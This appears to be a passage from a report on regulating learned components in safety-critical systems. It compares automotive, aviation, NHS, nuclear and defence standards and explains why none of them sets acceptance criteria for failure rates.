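Two NHS standards require the hospital and its supplier to write safety cases for health software, but neither specifies how many difficult images to collect or what score is good enough, so the hospital would have to take that precaution on its own initiative. Rules in other industries have different gaps. Some require an argument but let its author choose the evidence, while others list the evidence without requiring an argument.

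### The main rules in December 2026

Car makers have the most documents to follow. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It requires a safety case and lists the development methods expected at each level of risk, though Salay and colleagues found that many of its software methods don't apply to learned components. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It requires manufacturers to choose their own acceptance criteria and show that they have met them.

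ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to AI and calls for an assurance argument for the AI system. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues while a subject is still developing. ISO must convert it into a more permanent document or withdraw it within six years.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles now in its third edition (2023), centres on the safety case. Much of it lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning. It doesn't require a particular notation, design or test result, so an assessor can object that the case ignores a topic, but not that the car has failed a fixed test.

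On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the newest road rule, a regulation on automated driving systems, which drive the vehicle themselves (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The forum held two votes. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement. Only the 1958 agreement requires countries to accept each other's approvals.

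The 1958 version is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, which means at least 13 of the 62. Officials are also writing a guide to interpreting the rules, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The regulation could therefore take effect about two months before the guide is adopted.

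In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed its first formal rules for AI in November 2025. It sorts AI systems by how they divide authority with a person:

- Level 1A: the system helps a person take in information.
- Level 1B: it helps a person choose what to do.
- Level 2A: it carries out tasks that a person directs and can override.
- Level 2B: it shares the work with a person and can make some decisions under supervision.
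- Level 3A: it decides and acts by itself, and a person steps in only when alerted.
- Level 3B: it decides and acts with nobody supervising.

A classifier that showed its labels to radiologists would be at Level 1 on this scale, and one that reordered the queue without supervision would be at Level 3. The 2024 guidance stops at Level 2. Although the levels resemble the hospital's ladder of authority, EASA uses them to decide how much assurance a design needs, not to promote a system as its predictions are confirmed.

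SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are working on a single document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the drafting committee, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with publication due by 31 December.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which is for safety engineers in any industry, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties they need and methods to achieve them. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The document is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

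In Britain, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to the makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. The X-ray supplier would write a clinical safety case under the first and the hospital would write another under the second. Each also needs a hazard log and a clinician who takes responsibility for the work. The current versions of both standards date from 2018 and don't deal specifically with learned components.

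The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no separate method for AI, and its inspectors apply the same expectations to every safety case. In 2024, ONR published joint principles for AI with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, the same year. The directive makes named officers responsible for AI risks and applies alongside the ministry's existing safety rules, which already require safety cases.

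The table compares the editions dated in its second column, and later editions may change the answers.

| Document | Status | Is an argument required? | Is a method named? | Is evidence specified? | Is an acceptance criterion set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Yes | No | Yes, methods for each level of risk | For random hardware failures, not for software |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Yes | No | Kinds, not amounts | The manufacturer chooses it |
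| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Yes | No | Kinds, not amounts | The manufacturer derives it from the vehicle's requirements |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Yes | No | Topics to cover, not amounts | The manufacturer chooses it |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted June 2026; 1958 version not in force | Yes | Claims, arguments and evidence | Kinds, not amounts | In words only |
| EASA guidance | Issued 2024; rules proposed 2025 | No, a list of objectives | Yes, a development process | Yes, for each objective | Existing aircraft limits; none for learned components in general |
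| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | No, a list of objectives | Yes, a development process | Yes, more for worse failures | The system's designers set thresholds |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report, 2024 | No | No | Suggestions only | No |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | 2018 editions | Yes | No | A hazard log and a safety case report | The organisation chooses it |
| ONR's guide | June 2026 | Yes | No | Qualities of good evidence, not amounts | Legal dose limits, and risk as low as reasonably practicable |
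| JSP 936 | Issued 2024 | Yes, through existing safety rules | No | In general terms | Risk as low as reasonably practicable, through existing safety rules |

The aviation documents name a process and specify evidence but do not require an overall argument. Most of the others require an overall argument but do not name a process or specify evidence. None of the documents sets a maximum failure rate for learned components.

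### One detector under two rules

A car maker could use a sign-detecting neural network to find stop signs in camera images, and an aircraft maker could use the same network to warn taxiing pilots about No Entry signs, as in Pai's example.

Under the UN regulation, the authority assesses the whole driving system and doesn't approve the network separately. The car maker has to submit a safety case for the system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft regulation, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". The maker defines the operating domain, including road types, speed limits, weather and other road users. It identifies the hazards, explains how the design deals with them, and supports the explanation with simulations, track tests and road tests.

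An independent reviewer then assesses the safety case. The authority audits the maker's safety management, checks whether its simulations are credible, and may run its own tests. After the cars go on sale, the maker must monitor them and report serious incidents.

The rules for the driving itself are qualitative. Sidley quotes requirements that the system detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and that its driving "shall not cause a collision". A stop sign is clearly a relevant object, but no rule limits how often the network may miss one. The car maker sets that limit, perhaps relying on a map of known stop signs as a backup, and must persuade the authority that the limit is strict enough. The car maker could also choose a design with no separate sign detector, because the regulation does not require a particular technology.

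The aircraft maker would first ask what happens if the sign warning fails. Aviation engineers grade the worst effect of a failure from A, catastrophic, to E, no effect on safety. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), show that engineers may not use the draft for anything graded A or B. The draft also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model may not keep learning once in use. Pai's sign warning fits easily within these limits, because a missed warning counts as a minor failure, grade D.

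The engineers would then draw a boundary around the network and the data processing it needs. They treat everything inside the boundary as one unit, which the draft calls a machine learning constituent. They write requirements for its performance and its data, then meet a list of objectives and keep records to prove it. The objectives are more demanding where a failure would be more serious. Conventional software outside the boundary stays under the existing aviation guidelines. The aircraft company does not have to argue that meeting the objectives makes the network safe enough, because the committee made that judgement when it wrote the list.

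According to the slides, a deployed model is ordinary software and is either correct or incorrect. Such a model will always make some errors, but the slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. A network that misses the sign in one image out of 100 is therefore correct if its requirements permit that. Whether the model is correct then depends on the threshold, and Pai found that aviation guidance did not explain how to derive one.

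If the aircraft maker's network were used in the car, an aviation engineer would probably grade a missed stop sign above C, because it can kill people. The draft could then not be used unless an independent part of the car gave enough protection to lower the network's own grade. The UN regulation sets no such limit, so the car maker could rely on the network alone if it persuaded an authority that this was safe, but it would have no list of objectives to guide it.

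### Why the rules have not converged

Much of the difference comes from each industry's existing practice. The aviation committee says its draft does not change the existing standards for aircraft systems but fills a gap between them. Those standards list objectives, so the draft does too. British nuclear and health regulators already used safety cases and extended them to new technology.

Countries also regulate cars differently. In most of Europe, an authority approves a type of car before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, which by law must be objective and state what the vehicle has to do. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that sell cars in the United States, supported the UN regulation but argued that a safety case could not be a federal standard because it is a document, not a measure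 of the vehicle's performance. It suggested a separate rule on documentation, with audits after the cars go on sale. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

Other countries will also adapt the UN rules. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation that is based on the UN draft but has more detailed provisions. The EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, predate the UN's.

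These traditions explain why some rules require an argument and others a list of objectives, but not why the final column of the table has no failure rate for learned components. The car, aircraft and health industries work in quite different ways, yet all of them leave it to others to set that rate.

Another common explanation is that committees work slowly. SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. It published a review of the problem, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and by April 2025 its first ballot on the draft had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. It has deferred reinforcement learning to a second issue, and a report on how it differs is not due until mid-2027. Sidley says the UN rules took roughly ten years, although Connected Automated Driving's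 *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says only two of those years were intensive drafting.

Standards will usually lag behind the technology because a supplier could release a dozen versions of a classifier while a committee works through one set of comments. But this delay explains why some rules are late better than it explains why others are missing. The UN group had plenty of time to discuss how to judge which driving situations are critical for safety. Its testing sub-group could not agree on any of the several options it considered and proposed deleting that part of the guide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

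Committees also have few finished cases to learn from. The SMIRK team published a complete one, but for a car that exists only in a simulator, and no developer appears to have published one for a frontier model. With so few examples, a committee can't easily find out which kinds of evidence proved misleading once a system was in use, so it has to rely on what its members remember from projects they may not be free to discuss.

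Commercial secrecy and fear of liability are part of the reason. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that a safety case reveals design choices, test methods and the reasons behind important engineering decisions. It also fears that people suing a manufacturer would obtain the safety case and quote its internal analyses as admissions. That fear is reasonable, and it gives companies a motive to leave doubts out of the safety case, which is meant to record them. The SMIRK team's partners were nervous about liability even for a simulated car.

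ONR's inspectors can use what they learn from one nuclear operator when they question the next, even if neither safety case is public. The alliance would make this harder for cars, because it wants assessors to judge each system only against the regulation, without being influenced by anything they learned while assessing a competitor's. This would protect trade secrets, but an assessor who discovered from one company's safety case that a certain kind of roadworks causes errors in learned perception might be unable to ask the next company about roadworks.

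The main obstacle is that there is no agreed way to judge from a measured score whether a system's risk is acceptable. The UN regulation requires the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft neither defines this driver nor explains how to show that a car drives as well. It quotes an admission by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist".

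A rule that a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a careful driver leaves each manufacturer to estimate how safe careful drivers are. Kalra and Paddock compared self-driving cars with the average American driver, a benchmark that includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Suppose one manufacturer estimates that careful drivers have half the average death rate per mile, and another estimates a quarter. By a rough calculation using Kalra and Paddock's method, the first would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that its car meets the rule, and the second about 1.1 billion. Neither could drive that far before launch, so each would also have to choose another measure, such as hard braking or near misses, and argue that it predicts deaths.

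The alliance recommends using "absence of unreasonable risk" as the standard until researchers develop better measures. This is no easier to measure than the careful-driver standard, but it may suit manufacturers better because it doesn't commit them to a comparison they could visibly fail.

If researchers established this link for one industry, the other obstacles would matter less there. A committee could put a numerical requirement in the next edition of its standard, a court could apply it, and a company could show that its system met the requirement without publishing the whole design. Faster committees or more published cases would help researchers find the link, but could not replace it.

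### The case for leaving the method open

Many regulators have chosen, with good reason, not to prescribe a method. The UN's draft rules for automated vehicles rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks, as one of the UN group's chairs explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, praises this approach as "technology neutral" in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

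A fixed method can go out of date quickly. If the UN had required a separate test for every sign detector, the rule would not fit a car in which one network turns camera images into steering. The aviation draft is more specific, so a company that wants to use reinforcement learning in an aircraft can't use the draft at all. A detailed method can also encourage people to follow the steps without thinking about the hazards, as critics of prescriptive rules have long complained.

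The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects even to a partly fixed method. It says that manufacturers have organised their safety work in different ways, and that rewriting it as claims, arguments and evidence would be expensive without necessarily making anyone safer. It also objects to simulation rules that cover the qualifications of individual staff. This second objection is stronger, because an authority can judge a simulation by comparing its predictions with road tests, whoever wrote it. The objection to a set structure is weaker because an authority can't easily judge a safety case if it has to reconstruct the reasoning from thousands of pages.

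One method for all industries would probably be a mistake. A car can often stop when something goes wrong, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A hospital can run its classifier for 150 days with the labels hidden and count the mistakes, so it may rely mainly on measured failure rates. A nuclear operator cannot wait for enough meltdowns to estimate a failure rate, so it needs an argument about the design of its protection systems.

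This is a good reason to allow different arguments and notations, but a weaker reason to leave evidence and acceptance criteria unspecified within a single industry. ONR lets operators write their cases as they like, but the law limits radiation dose, and inspectors can compare each new case with decades of earlier ones. An authority that receives its first safety case for a driverless car has no comparable legal limit and no earlier cases to consult.

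The Alliance for Automotive Innovation similarly says that rules about process depend on the judgement of the people who apply them, and that using outside reviewers doesn't solve this. It adds that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess these safety cases in the depth that the UN text expects. The alliance has an interest in lighter review, but it identifies real gaps. The draft it was commenting on allowed the independent reviewer to be an employee of the manufacturer and stated no qualifications for the role. Researchers are still working out how to assess safety cases. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), published about six weeks after the alliance's comments, proposes a way to judge how well the evidence supports each claim.

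Mutual recognition makes these gaps more serious. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others, so a manufacturer could apply to the least demanding authority. At the January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for competent authorities also apply to countries that only receive approved cars. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country may therefore have nobody able to spot a weak safety case, even if it is entitled to complain about one.

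Regulators can deal with part of this without prescribing a method. One proposal for the UN guide, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines the level of a competent and careful driver. If one company assumed half the average death rate and another a quarter, an authority could then see the difference and ask why. The UN group also plans further work in 2026 to 2028 on safety cases and how to generate evidence for them, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
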